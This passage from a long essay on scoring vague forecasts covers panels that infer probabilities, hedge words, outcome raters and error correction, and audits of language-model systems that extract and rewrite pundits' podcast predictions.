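Lehner and colleagues checked whether hindsight had affected the readings. Their readers read eleven of the documents in 2010, three or four years after publication. They read the other three, Stratfor's 2011 forecasts for the Middle East and Africa, in March 2011, with most of the year still to come. If hindsight had affected the readings, the older documents should have looked more accurate. The researchers compared the average probability for events that happened with the average for events that didn't. The gap was smaller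 for the older Stratfor documents (0.15) than for the 2011 ones (0.37). Calibration was about the same, at 0.15 away from perfect for the older documents and 0.13 for the 2011 ones.

The researchers concluded that their data showed no sign of hindsight. Their test is weaker than it looks, partly because the two groups of documents forecast different events. The paper's averages for individual documents also don't match its totals. Combining them gives gaps of about 0.12 and 0.22 instead of 0.15 and 0.37, although the 2011 documents still have the larger gap. Most of that difference comes from the forecast for Sudan, in which readers gave 14 events that didn't happen an average probability of 0.075. Without that document, the events that didn't happen in 2011 would have had a higher average probability than the ones that did.

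A better test would be to give the same document to people who know the outcome and people who don't. The researchers recommend a similar approach, with a panel that includes some readers who know little about the subject.

### Readers' own opinions

Readers may also report their own views instead of the author's. Stastny and Lehner collected the data needed to check this directly. They wrote 99 forecasting questions from 41 US intelligence reports and recruited five experienced analysts. Before opening a report, each analyst gave a personal probability for the event. She then read the report and gave the probability it implied, having been told to "consider only what is written in the analytical product". Prices on a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies were more accurate than these inferred probabilities.

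In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) argued that the readers could not have put their own opinions aside so soon after writing them down. The correlation between their personal and inferred probabilities was 0.52. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the forecasts they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252. Mandel thought the study had mostly measured the five readers.

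Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, pointed out that two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Suppose someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out a weather site's forecast. The two lists will match closely because both have warm summers and cold winters, even though the guesses did not affect the copying.

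They therefore compared each reader's inferred probabilities with the other readers' personal probabilities, which could not have influenced her. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 for a reader's own two sets. The difference between the squares (0.43² − 0.26²) is 0.12, so roughly 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities came from readers' own opinions. This is a rough estimate from five people, and for some pairs of readers the correlation between readers was higher than the correlation within one reader. Still, it shows that Mandel's 0.52 overstated the problem.

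They also questioned whether a hedged phrase has a true probability that readers could get wrong, since an author who writes "fair chance" may have had nothing more exact in mind. On this view, a panel measures the accuracy of a report as its readers understood it, and their biases are part of that understanding. This is a sensible way to judge a report, because officials act on what they take it to mean. It is less fair to the author, who can reasonably object to being scored on a stranger's reading. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore specify the kind of reader whose interpretation it reflects.

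The order of the questions is easy to improve. In the 2011 part of the earlier study, readers gave the inferred probability before their own, so they had not already settled on a personal number when they made the inference. A scorer could also collect the two probabilities from different people.

### Asking the author

Only the author knows what probability she meant, and asking her can settle it. In 1961, a telephone call to General Gray would have been enough to learn what he meant by "fair chance." Asking works best before the outcome is known, because afterward an author may remember the phrase as meaning whatever suits her. Telling her that the Brier score will apply also gives her a reason to answer honestly.

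Some authors won't say what probability they meant. Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that readers tend to take a number as the product of a formal statistical analysis, and that numbers would make their reports easier to misread. Commentators have another reason to refuse, since a number could embarrass them.

In late 2015 Tetlock tried to get around this with a public challenge to prominent pundits, run by the Good Judgment Project and its commercial offshoot. An ideologically balanced panel would infer each pundit's probabilities, and the pundit could then correct them. The project's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, would answer the same questions so that their accuracy could be compared with the pundit's. If readers' opinions affect how they interpret predictions, the errors of left-wing and right-wing panelists should partly cancel.

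The panel's readings of a phrase often varied widely, such as from 20% to 80% for "distinct possibility". For simplicity, the organizers used the midpoint of each range. Former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers had written that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel's range for this was 70% to 99%, so the organizers assigned it 85%. The superforecasters gave 72%. Tetlock did the same for articles by Paul Krugman, Thomas Friedman and Peggy Noonan.

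Using the midpoint can change who wins. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would score 0.02 at 85% and beat the superforecasters' 0.08. At 70%, the bottom of the panel's range, he would score 0.09 and lose. If inflation went above target, he would lose at 85% and win at 70%. Somebody would also have had to choose a date and decide which countries' inflation he meant, because his sentence specifies neither.

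The challenge doesn't seem to have got much further. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, the funder gave Tetlock $500,000 in March 2016 for work that was expected to include it. The challenge was still in the early stages of planning, and Tetlock didn't expect to have much time for it. Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that the challenge "or something like it" would convert at least five more vague predictions by the end of 2016, though an arbiter would need to decide what counted as "something like it".

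No scores from the challenge appear to have been published. Good Ventures' *UPenn — Philip Tetlock's Forecasting Project* dates the next large grant to July 2017. That grant, which eventually came to $1.55 million, funded a different project, a system meant to improve reasoning in group discussions, and Open Philanthropy's description of it doesn't mention pundits. The challenge therefore shows that panels can put numbers on famous columnists' predictions, but it doesn't show whether the columnists would correct those numbers or whether the scores would have been informative.

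### Keeping a range

A scorer who doesn't want to pick a single probability can calculate the score at several points in the range. This is practical when a commentator has used the same word many times. Suppose she has called ten events "likely". The table shows her average Brier score under three readings of the word, depending on how many of the events happened.

| Reading of "likely" | Seven of ten happen | Nine of ten happen |
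|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| 75% | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| 85% | 0.233 | 0.093 |

If seven of the ten events happen, the choice of reading hardly matters. If nine happen, her score at 60% is almost twice her score at 85%, and the honest course is to publish both scores. For each score, the scorer has to apply one reading to all ten events instead of choosing whichever suits each outcome.

A range is most useful for comparing people. If one commentator beats another at every reading, the vagueness of the words doesn't affect the result. If the order changes between readings, as it does with Summers and the superforecasters, the scorer should call the comparison undecided. Using only the midpoint would not show whether the order changes. It would also turn the panel's range of 20% to 80% for "distinct possibility" into 50%, as if the author had given even odds.

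### "Could" and "risk"

Some words hardly narrow the range of probabilities. "Could" rules out only impossibility. "Risk" usually implies that an event would be bad and that the author wants people to worry, but the chance might be 5% or 50%. In the Canadian reports, about 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", and the analysts did not assign these a number because they were too imprecise. Commentators have no managers asking them to be clearer, and some probably hedge more often than that.

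Forecasts that use these words can still be scored. Mandel and Barnes did so as a check, assigning each one a probability of 0.50, and the analysts' average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. That is still good, so the main result did not depend on leaving the vague forecasts out. But a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the check shows how much these forecasts change the average without showing whether the analysts knew anything.

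Using the quiz's median of 40% for "could happen" can reward a columnist for naming improbable events. Suppose she lists ten disasters that could happen, and one does. At 40% each, her average score is 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by assigning 50% to each, even though she may have had no idea which one would occur.

Another option is to record only the range of probabilities that the words allow. This works when the words rule something out. Summers's "tilt heavily toward" must mean more than 50%, so his forecast was wrong in direction if inflation ended up above target, whatever number he had in mind. It doesn't work for a bare "could", which allows such a wide range that the score could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A "risk" claim sometimes means that an event has become more probable than it was, which a single outcome can't test. Cliff Asness said the warning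 to Ben Bernanke about inflation was a claim of this kind.

Dropping such claims is simplest, but it rewards vagueness. The best compromise is probably to leave them out of the main score, publish how many there were, and give a second score with each of them at 0.50, as Mandel and Barnes did. A panel should still read the claims before the scorer drops them, because the surrounding text may show how likely the writer thinks the event is. For example, a columnist who writes that a bank "could fail" and then tells readers to move their money out by Friday has implied a fairly high probability, which a table that only looks up "could" would miss.

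## Using language models to extract and rewrite claims

Finding and interpreting forecasts by hand is slow. In *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) had five expert annotators label the stock tips in 43 hours of YouTube videos. It took them 457 hours, more than ten for each hour of video. A language model can process the transcripts far faster, so a scorer could cover everything a commentator has said instead of a sample of 20 columns.

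In 2025 David Schnurr built a system that extracted, rewrote and graded the predictions it found on *All-In*, a podcast on which four technology investors, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, discuss business and politics. He reported that Palihapitiya had the lowest accuracy and Friedberg the highest. That ranking depends on whether the system correctly recorded what the four men predicted. Readers can easily check this because Schnurr's site prints the speaker's words beside each rewritten prediction.

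### From a recording to a list of predictions

The system first transcribes each episode, and transcription errors can carry through to the end. On *OpenAI's GPT-5 Flop, AI's Unlimited Market, China's Big Advantage, Rise in Socialism* (2025), the project's page for an August 2025 episode, a speaker passes on a forecast by "Secretary rice", evidently meaning Chris Wright, the US energy secretary. Palihapitiya's estimate of 30 million electric vehicles in 2030 was transcribed as "in 20, 30, 30 million electric vehicles", but the rewriting step corrected it.

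Next, the system labels each passage with the speaker's name. It compares voices by converting stretches of audio into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when two clips contain the same voice. When a host repeats somebody else's forecast, the label identifies the host rather than the person who made the forecast.

A language model then looks for predictions and rewrites them. Jonny Spicer, who used a model to repeat part of Arb's work on the science fiction writers, has published two prompts for this step. In the first, he instructs the model to write predictions about AI as "clear, declarative" statements and leave out vague ones. The prompt also includes the year of the text, so that "in ten years" in a 2021 essay becomes 2031. If the author gave no time frame, the instruction is to "use your best judgment to assign a reasonable resolution year".

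The model misses some predictions on its first reading, so Spicer's second prompt gives it the first list and asks for any it overlooked. The prompt mentions predictions implied by a description, conditional predictions, comparisons ("X will happen before Y") and negative predictions ("X won't happen until..."). Each new prediction must be distinct from those already listed, so this step also removes duplicates.

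The required output format conflicts with some of these instructions. Each entry has only two fields, a statement and a year. The second prompt tells the model to check that "the confidence level" matches the text, but there is no field for confidence, and the first prompt gives an entry with a confidence of 0.8 as an example of invalid output. Predictions worded "will probably" and "will certainly" can therefore come out the same. There is also no field for the original sentence, so a reader has to search the source to check a rewrite. One of the second prompt's sample predictions is that AI assistants will be used "in over 50% of office workflows by 2027". A model that imitates this example will supply percentages that the author never gave.

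Some projects use existing propositions instead of writing new ones. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026) pairs podcast speakers' claims with contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. Each contract has a deadline and rules for settling it, and its price gives a probability to compare with the speaker's view. However, only 20 of the 33 picks had prices for both two days before and two days after the episode came out. The contract's event may also differ from the one the speaker had in mind, so the pairing should be checked as carefully as a rewrite.

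### Friedberg on socialism

In the August 2025 episode, Friedberg said that everybody was unhappy, then added, "Socialism will sweep over this nation, I fear". The system rewrote this as a prediction that in the coming years "socialist policies and political movements will become dominant nationwide", causing broad public dissatisfaction.

"Dominant nationwide" is a fair attempt at "sweep over this nation", but the rest of the rewrite is looser. Friedberg didn't say that socialism would cause the unhappiness, and he may have meant that unhappiness would cause socialism. The rewrite also drops "I fear", which probably expressed dislike more than doubt. The biggest change is the addition of "in the coming years". The system's explanation of its grade included the claim that the prediction "explicitly refers to" the coming years, so the grading step had treated the rewriter's addition as Friedberg's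 own words. It marked the claim inconclusive because too little time had passed. Taken literally, Friedberg's sentence has no deadline, so no amount of time could prove it false.

Schnurr had two models grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of right-or-wrong verdicts. If both models grade the same rewrite, their agreement doesn't show whether the rewrite is good.

### Invented deadlines and thresholds

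Adding a deadline to a prediction can change how it is scored. *Biden chaos, Soft landing secured?* (2025), the project's page for a July 2024 episode, quotes Palihapitiya predicting a "Deep Throat, Watergate style leak" about President Biden's condition. The rewrite adds that the leak will happen before the 2024 election, and the system marked the prediction wrong, partly because the most detailed accounts of a cover-up appeared in books published in 2025. The election is a reasonable guess at the deadline, since the hosts were discussing whether Biden would stay in the race, but the quote contains no date and the rewrite doesn't mark the deadline as a guess.

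Rewriting a claim can change its threshold in the speaker's favor. Calacanis said of Tesla's Optimus and similar robots that "those things are only going to cost 20 grand". The rewrite made this "roughly US$20,000 per unit (order-of-magnitude)", which could cover almost anything from a few thousand dollars to $60,000. The system marked him right even though Tesla was not yet selling Optimus to outside customers. Its evidence included a Chinese robot announced at about $5,900.

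In the same episode a speaker called it "very unlikely that we get back to a two handle" on inflation. A "two handle" is traders' slang for a rate from 2.0% to 2.9%, and "three handle" is interpreted the same way on the August 2025 page. But here the claim was rewritten as inflation "will not sustainably return to 2%". By that standard the question was still open in November 2025, and the system marked it inconclusive. By the speaker's own standard the prediction already looked wrong, because inflation had been below 2.4% that spring. He could reply that he meant a lasting return, but the rewrite should not add that qualification for him.

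### Hedges and conditions

That rewrite also turned "very unlikely" into "will not". Another dropped "probably" from Calacanis's prediction that if the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, "we'll probably see a three handle again", and stated that inflation would rise to that level. If "probably" means 75% and the flat statement means 95%, a wrong prediction scores 0.56 with the hedge and 0.90 without it.

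A single rewrite can strengthen one part of a claim and weaken another. Friedberg saw "great reason to be optimistic that there's going to be extraordinary ROI" (return on investment) from spending on AI infrastructure. In the rewrite, the returns "will be demonstrably positive", which makes the claim more certain but the predicted return much smaller. The system keeps some hedges. Palihapitiya predicted at least a "complicated couple of quarters" for AI companies and "probably a complicated year", which the system rewrote as "likely about a full year".

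Dropping a condition can be worse. Sacks said that "assuming Apple gets that right, everyone's going to upgrade their iPhones", where "that" was a version of Siri running on Apple's own language model. The rewrite begins "When Apple releases the iPhone 16" with such a model, as if the release were certain. Apple delayed the new Siri, so the prediction was never tested. According to the explanation, the condition "still hasn't occurred", but the prediction is marked wrong anyway.

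Calacanis said that "Trump will beat Biden", and the rewrite helped him by adding the condition that Biden remained the nominee. Biden withdrew, so the system called that part of the claim unverifiable. The added condition makes sense, because Calacanis also predicted that the Democrats would hurry through a process to replace Biden. Still, he had not stated it, and the rewrite of another host's claim dropped a condition that host had stated. Both changes affected the verdicts.

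### Whose forecast it is, and whether it is one

"Secretary rice" forecast that the United States was "likely" to have an advanced nuclear reactor "deployed or started production" within 18 months. The speaker added "but we'll see". The system credited the prediction to Friedberg and left out both the secretary and the doubt. Its version also counted a reactor that had only "begun construction". According to the system's own explanation, builders broke ground on one in Idaho in 2024, so this version had arguably come true before anyone made the prediction.

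Palihapitiya's figure of 30 million electric vehicles also came from someone else. He introduced it with "I think the estimate is" and used it as an input to a calculation. The predictions listed on the same page include Calacanis's remark that applicants for conference scholarships would typically hear back in a week.

Jokes are hard to spot in a transcript because it doesn't record laughter or tone. "A whistleblower will emerge in the next ten days" may have been a serious forecast about Biden or just showmanship. A coder who suspects a joke should listen to the recording.

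### Missed and repeated claims

Palihapitiya said that if the Democrats pushed Biden out, they would choose Kamala Harris. The rewrite is accurate, but it includes Biden's removal only as a condition, although Palihapitiya had said it "does seem probably more likely than not". That was a second prediction with an unusually clear probability, and it came true nine days after the episode was released. Predictions in subordinate clauses are easy to miss because nothing marks them as predictions.

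The July 2024 page includes the whistleblower prediction twice. One entry sets a ten-day deadline for him to come forward. The other, drawn from a remark that he would appear "this month", combines his appearance with a prediction that the Democrats would hold a "speedrun" to pick a new nominee. The system marked both entries wrong. It accepted that the speedrun had happened, but it rejected the combined claim because the whistleblower had not appeared. The whistleblower prediction therefore counted as a miss twice, and the correct speedrun prediction earned no credit.

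### Hindsight in the rewriting

A model trained after an event may know the outcome, which can affect how it words a claim. In one case, the speaker had said "speedrun" while the hosts were discussing a "speedrun primary". The rewrite widened this to a "primary or selection process" to "choose or ratify" a nominee. That wording fits what the Democrats did in August 2024, when delegates confirmed Harris, the only qualified candidate, in an online vote. The system marked this forecast right, and on the same page it also marked Palihapitiya right for predicting that there would be no speedrun primary.

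A single case can't show whether hindsight caused this, since a model might have produced the broader wording anyway. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) suggests a way to test for it. The paper studies forecasts that Llama 3.3 makes from news stories and earnings calls, and splits its material at December 2023, when the model's training data ends. Someone checking an extraction system could likewise compare its rewrites of episodes from before and after its model's cutoff. If the added details match later events only in the older episodes, hindsight is the likely reason.

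### How faithful is extraction when someone measures it?

The best results come from research on fact-checking. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested a method called Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Claimify first drops content that can't be verified, then checks for ambiguity, and finally splits each sentence into separate claims. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, it returns no claim. It puts inferred details in brackets so that readers can see what it added.

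The researchers checked whether the source entailed each extracted claim, meaning the claim must be true if the source is. Of the 12,406 claims that Claimify extracted, 99% passed, compared with 89% to 99% for three other methods. A language model judged entailment, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of the 80 claims they labeled by hand, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

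A system can also get a high entailment score by extracting very little. The rival method VeriScore did as well as Claimify on entailment but captured only 56% of the checkable information in the answers, compared with 88% for Claimify. When the researchers restored missing context to Claimify's claims, the fact-check verdict or the evidence for it changed for about a fifth of them.

Copilot's answers are tidy prose about checkable facts, whereas podcast talk is full of interruptions and half-finished sentences. A forecast also needs a deadline and a degree of confidence as well as a fact. The researchers say political speeches still need testing, and they didn't measure how accurately Claimify spots ambiguity, which is its most useful feature for commentary. If that feature worked on Friedberg's remark about socialism, Claimify would probably return nothing, which would be better than inventing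 a time frame.

*VideoConviction* is closer to punditry. It covers 288 videos from 22 YouTube channels about stocks, in which annotators marked 687 recommendations and recorded the ticker symbol, the action (such as buy or sell) and the speaker's conviction on a scale from 1 to 3. Galarnyk and colleagues then tested 22 model set-ups on extracting the same information, some from transcripts alone and some from the video as well. The table shows the best F1 score among them. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of real items that the model found), and a perfect score is 100.

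| Material given to the model | Ticker | Ticker and action | Ticker, action and conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video or transcript | 66 | 47 | 24 |
| Only the relevant segment | 86 | 54 | 28 |

Models often mistook general commentary for a recommendation. Some of the drop from left to right is inevitable because each column requires one more correct answer, but models still did poorly on the last step, rating conviction. On single segments, the score of DeepSeek-V3, the best model for conviction, fell from 51 to 28, so it matched the annotators' conviction rating in only about 55% of the cases where it had the ticker and action right. Random guessing among three levels would match about a third of the time.

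The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But none of the videos was longer than 12 minutes, and the test used a fixed list of fields. A model would have many more chances to make mistakes on a two-hour political podcast.

Research on company documents provides less direct evidence. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two undergraduates checked how a model had identified the information sources, topics and methods in 198 passages from equity research reports, which analysts write to advise investors. They judged 73% of its readings accurate, but the task wasn't specific to forecasts and a reading had to reflect everything in the passage, so the figure doesn't show how well models extract forecasts. *From Text to Alpha* (2025) used a model to extract targets from the disclosures of large US companies and found that the results helped predict stock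 returns. This is evidence that the extractions are useful, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate, since investors can profit from one that slightly misstates what an executive said. *Effective Performance Measurement* (2026) covers extracting performance figures from earnings calls, and those figures usually describe past results.

Anyone building a pundit tracker needs to know how often a model's rewritten forecasts match those that trained people extract independently from the same commentary, but no published study seems to have tested this. Spicer's comparison with Arb's list comes closest, but it covers books by three science fiction writers.

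### How models read hedges

If a model also assigns the probabilities, it has to interpret words like "likely" and "possible" as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched their numbers almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. If an event described as "possible" didn't happen, the forecast would score 0.26 using the models' number and 0.14 using the human one.

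Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but did not correct the upward shift, and it caused errors in a few. One small model, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes reversed the scale when it gave an explanation, and once assigned "impossible" a 90% chance.

The researchers also tested whether models could convert numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, especially since rewriting a claim often replaces one hedge with another.

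Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the hedges that models themselves write. They compiled a table of the numbers people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They then used these numbers to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests but often did worse than other methods. They too found that models attach more certainty to "possible" than people do.

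Both studies looked at hedges apart from any pundit's argument, and context adds another problem. Belem and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), found that models give a speaker's hedge a higher number when the statement matches their prior knowledge, and that this effect is much larger than in people. This is a serious flaw for scoring old forecasts, because a model that has information about the outcomes could read "likely" as 85% in a forecast that came true and 65% in one that failed. The scores would then overstate the forecaster's discrimination.

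One remedy is to replace the event with a neutral label, so the model reads "it is very unlikely that X will happen". This hides the outcome but also removes clues in the surrounding text, such as a columnist's advice to withdraw money by Friday. A scorer could get the model's readings with and without the label, then send claims to human readers when the two differ widely.

### Auditing an extraction system

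Many of these failures are easier to prevent if the model's output has separate fields for the exact quotation, the person whose forecast it is, any condition, the hedge in the speaker's own words, and the deadline or "none stated". The model should put details it infers in brackets, as in Claimify, and should be allowed to answer that a claim is too ambiguous to rewrite.

Anyone with a few willing readers can then test the system:

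1. **Build a reference list.** Pick columns or transcripts at random. Two people extract the predictions separately, without seeing the model's output, and record how often they agree before they settle their differences.
2. **Calculate precision and recall.** Match each of the model's claims to the reference list and count the matches.
3. **Check entailment in both directions.** For each match, ask whether the rewrite must be true if the speaker is right, and whether the speaker must be right if the rewrite is true. Leave hedges out of this step.
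4. **Count the added specifics.** List every date, number, place or named person in the rewrite that neither the quotation nor its context supports.
5. **Measure the shift in probability.** One group of readers infers a probability from the original passage, and another infers it from the rewrite.

The third step has to test in both directions because each direction catches a different kind of error. A rewrite that adds a deadline or drops a condition fails the first check because it claims more than the speaker did. A rewrite that loosens a threshold passes the first check but fails the second because it claims less. Making a vague claim testable almost always requires adding detail, so failing the first check is acceptable if the rewrite marks what it added.

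In an invented example, two coders read 20 columns and find 68 possible predictions between them. They agree on 44 before any discussion and settle on a reference list of 60. The model extracts 80 claims, and 48 match the list.

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Coders' agreement before discussion | 44 of 68 (65%) |
| Precision | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Recall | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Passes both entailment checks | 32 of 48 (67%) |
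| Claims more than the author did | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Claims less than the author did | 4 of 48 (8%) |
| Added specifics | 13, including 8 deadlines |
| Average probability inferred from the original | 0.66 |
| Average probability inferred from the rewrite | 0.78 |

The model found 48 of the 60 predictions on the reference list (80%) but rewrote only 32 of them faithfully (53% of the list). The coders should also check the 32 extracted claims that match nothing on the list before calling them errors, because people overlook predictions too. If five of them turn out to be real predictions, the reference list grows to 65, precision rises to 53 of 80 (66%) and recall to 53 of 65 (82%).

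The shift in probability is large enough to change a verdict on the columnist. Suppose 60% of the events happen and, for simplicity, every forecast equals the average. At 0.66, her Brier score is 0.244, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Rewriting alone moves the average to 0.78 and her score to 0.272, which is worse than 0.25. The auditor should also report the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, because rewrites that raise some probabilities and lower others could average out to no change.

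A recall of 80% measured on sixty predictions could easily be 70% or 90% in a larger sample. Anyone who plans to rank commentators should audit the system's output for each one separately, because error rates may differ between them. For example, a system that drops hedges makes a cautious columnist look overconfident but has little effect on one who never hedges.

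## Judging whether the event happened

Even if the rewrite is faithful and the probability is fair, the score will be wrong if somebody marks the outcome wrongly. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't, so one mistaken verdict can change the score far more than reading "likely" as 80% instead of 70%. Election results are seldom hard to judge, but other outcomes can be. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq predicted that Syria would keep taking "less than adequate measures" against foreign fighters crossing the border, and to score that prediction somebody had to decide what would have been adequate.

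### Raters who haven't seen the forecast

Lehner and colleagues had outcome raters judge whether each event happened. The raters saw neither the documents nor the probabilities that readers had inferred from them. The researchers put each event in the past tense, added the period it covered and removed any sign of whether the document's author had expected it. Some raters were specialists in the subject, and others were document researchers, who are experts in finding information. Each rater did the research alone, and at least one specialist rated the events from each document.

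Hiding the forecast from raters matters most when the event is vague, because their opinion of the forecaster can more easily affect their judgment. A rater who admires a columnist may count two days of protests as "unrest", while one who dislikes her may not. Working alone matters because raters who confer first can talk one another into the same mistake, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

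The blinding was incomplete. Authors mostly mention events they expect, and 114 of the 187 forecasts that received a verdict had probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9. A rater who knew where the list came from could therefore guess that most of the events had been forecast to happen. Scorers could fix this by reversing half of the statements at random, so that some raters see "outside actors were a major driver of violence" and others see "outside actors were not a major driver of violence".

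Raters answered on a five-point scale: true, "not sure, but I tend to think that it occurred", "I don't know", the equivalent tentative no, and false. The researchers offered the two tentative options only to get more verdicts from people who might otherwise have said they didn't know, and then counted those answers as plain true or false. This worked as a way to get answers, but it gave hunches the same weight as confident judgments.

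Raters could also answer "I don't know" for two different reasons, either because they couldn't find out what had happened or because the statement was too vague for anyone to judge. More research might solve the first problem but not the second, so it would be better to give each its own answer. Raters also need a way to say that it is too early to tell. Schnurr's system for grading the *All-In* podcast uses "inconclusive" for this and has a separate "ambiguous" label.

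### Estimating how often raters are wrong

When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers accepted any verdict that was not contradicted, and used a third rater for some events. This gave 115 events judged true and 72 judged false. Because paired raters disagreed about a fifth of the time, some of those 187 judgments must be wrong.

The rate of agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose each rater is right with probability q and the raters make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)²:

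agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.79 gives 2q² − 2q + 0.21 = 0, so q = (1 + √0.58)/2, or about 0.88. (The other solution, 0.12, describes raters who are nearly always wrong.) A single rater is therefore wrong about one time in eight. When two raters agree, they are both wrong about 2% of the time, since 0.12²/(0.88² + 0.12²) is 0.018.

Errors of this kind pull frequencies toward 50%. Suppose 75% of a set of events really happened and the raters are 90% accurate. They correctly mark 0.75 × 0.9 of the events as true and wrongly mark another 0.25 × 0.1 as true, for a total of 70%. A forecaster who said 75% each time would look slightly overconfident when she was perfectly calibrated. The calculation also works backward:

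true rate = (observed rate + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

With an observed rate of 0.70 and q of 0.9, that is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

Lehner and colleagues applied a version of this correction at each probability level, adjusting more for events that rested on one rater's judgment than for events on which two raters agreed. Readers had assigned a probability of about 0.9 to 51 events, and raters marked 41 of them (80.4%) true. The correction raised this share to 84.2%. Across the whole set, it hardly changed the results.

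The researchers also tried accepting a verdict only if it was at least 85% likely to be correct, which gave the same 115 and 72. This is only limited reassurance, because under their assumptions a single rater's uncontradicted verdict is 88% likely to be correct and so always passes. A 90% threshold would have excluded every event that rested on a single rater.

The 88% estimate depends on those assumptions, and independence is the least plausible of them, since raters consult the same newspapers. If misleading coverage led both raters to the same wrong judgment on one event in ten, their 79% overall agreement would imply that each is right only about 78% of the time.

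The correction also assumes that raters are as likely to miss an event that happened as to imagine one that didn't, but missing an obscure event seems much easier than imagining one. If raters miss 15% of the events that happened and imagine none, they will record a true rate of 20% as 17%. A correction that assumes 90% accuracy in both directions would then lower the figure to about 9%. Since the correction also tends to make forecasters look better calibrated, a scorer should publish the uncorrected figures beside it.

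### Half-right forecasts

The middle steps on Lehner's scale record how sure the rater is, whereas other scales record how much of the forecast came true. For example, a rater can be certain that half of a prediction happened.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry, ends each edition with about ten forecasts and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and since graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The table shows how the overall score depends on how partials are counted. The report gives the first two versions of that score.

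| Forecasts made in | Hits only | Half credit for partials | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (10 forecasts) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 (10 forecasts) | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years (69 forecasts) | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 forecasts did either much worse than the 2024 ones or exactly as well, depending almost entirely on how one counts partials. Five of the ten were partials, a rating the forecasters give their own forecasts.

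State of AI Report doesn't always award partials consistently. Its page with the full scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives a one-line reason for each verdict. A 2019 forecast required at least five new startups in quantum machine learning. State of AI Report found about four and gave it a partial. A 2021 forecast required small models to match a record of 90.88% on an image-recognition test. The best reached 89.53%, and the forecast was scored a hit, although State of AI Report defines a threshold that is approached but not crossed as a partial.

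Some forecasts are graded "partial" when they should stay open because it is too early to judge them. One group of forecasters predicted in 2023 that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. They graded the forecast a partial and explained, "Not yet, but there's still time." They also gave a partial to their forecast that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm and governors' elections. Critics of data centers had won primaries by then, but the effect on the November results was still unknown.

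The authors promise never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. However, a note on the scorecard discloses that the 2024 report broadened the wording of one forecast, about a large AI company and a chipmaker, to "acquires or builds". They graded it a hit, partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips. They deserve credit for disclosing the change, since few forecasters leave enough of a record for others to find such changes.

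Outsiders have generally found them strict. A blog post, *2025 state of ai report and predictions* (2025), called the 5 out of 10 they gave their 2024 forecasts "tough but fair" and quoted the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought they could have claimed 7 or 8. But a year later the authors marked as correct their prediction that "a major AI lab" would return to releasing its best models openly to please the US government, citing releases and promises by Nvidia, Poolside and Reflection. The blogger, writing before the outcome, would have counted at most five labs as major and thought xAI was the only realistic candidate.

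Partial credit also works badly with probability forecasts. If a scorer enters a half-right event as 0.5, someone who forecast 0.9 scores 0.16, and someone who forecast 0.5 gets a perfect 0. A better method is to split a forecast into its conditions before the outcome is known and score each one. If nobody did this, the scorer can mark the forecast false as written and add a note that it came close.

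### The Kurzweil assessments

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later graded himself and counted 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 127 of 147 in another tally. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, published *Assessing Kurzweil*, in which volunteers rated 172 statements from the book as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false.

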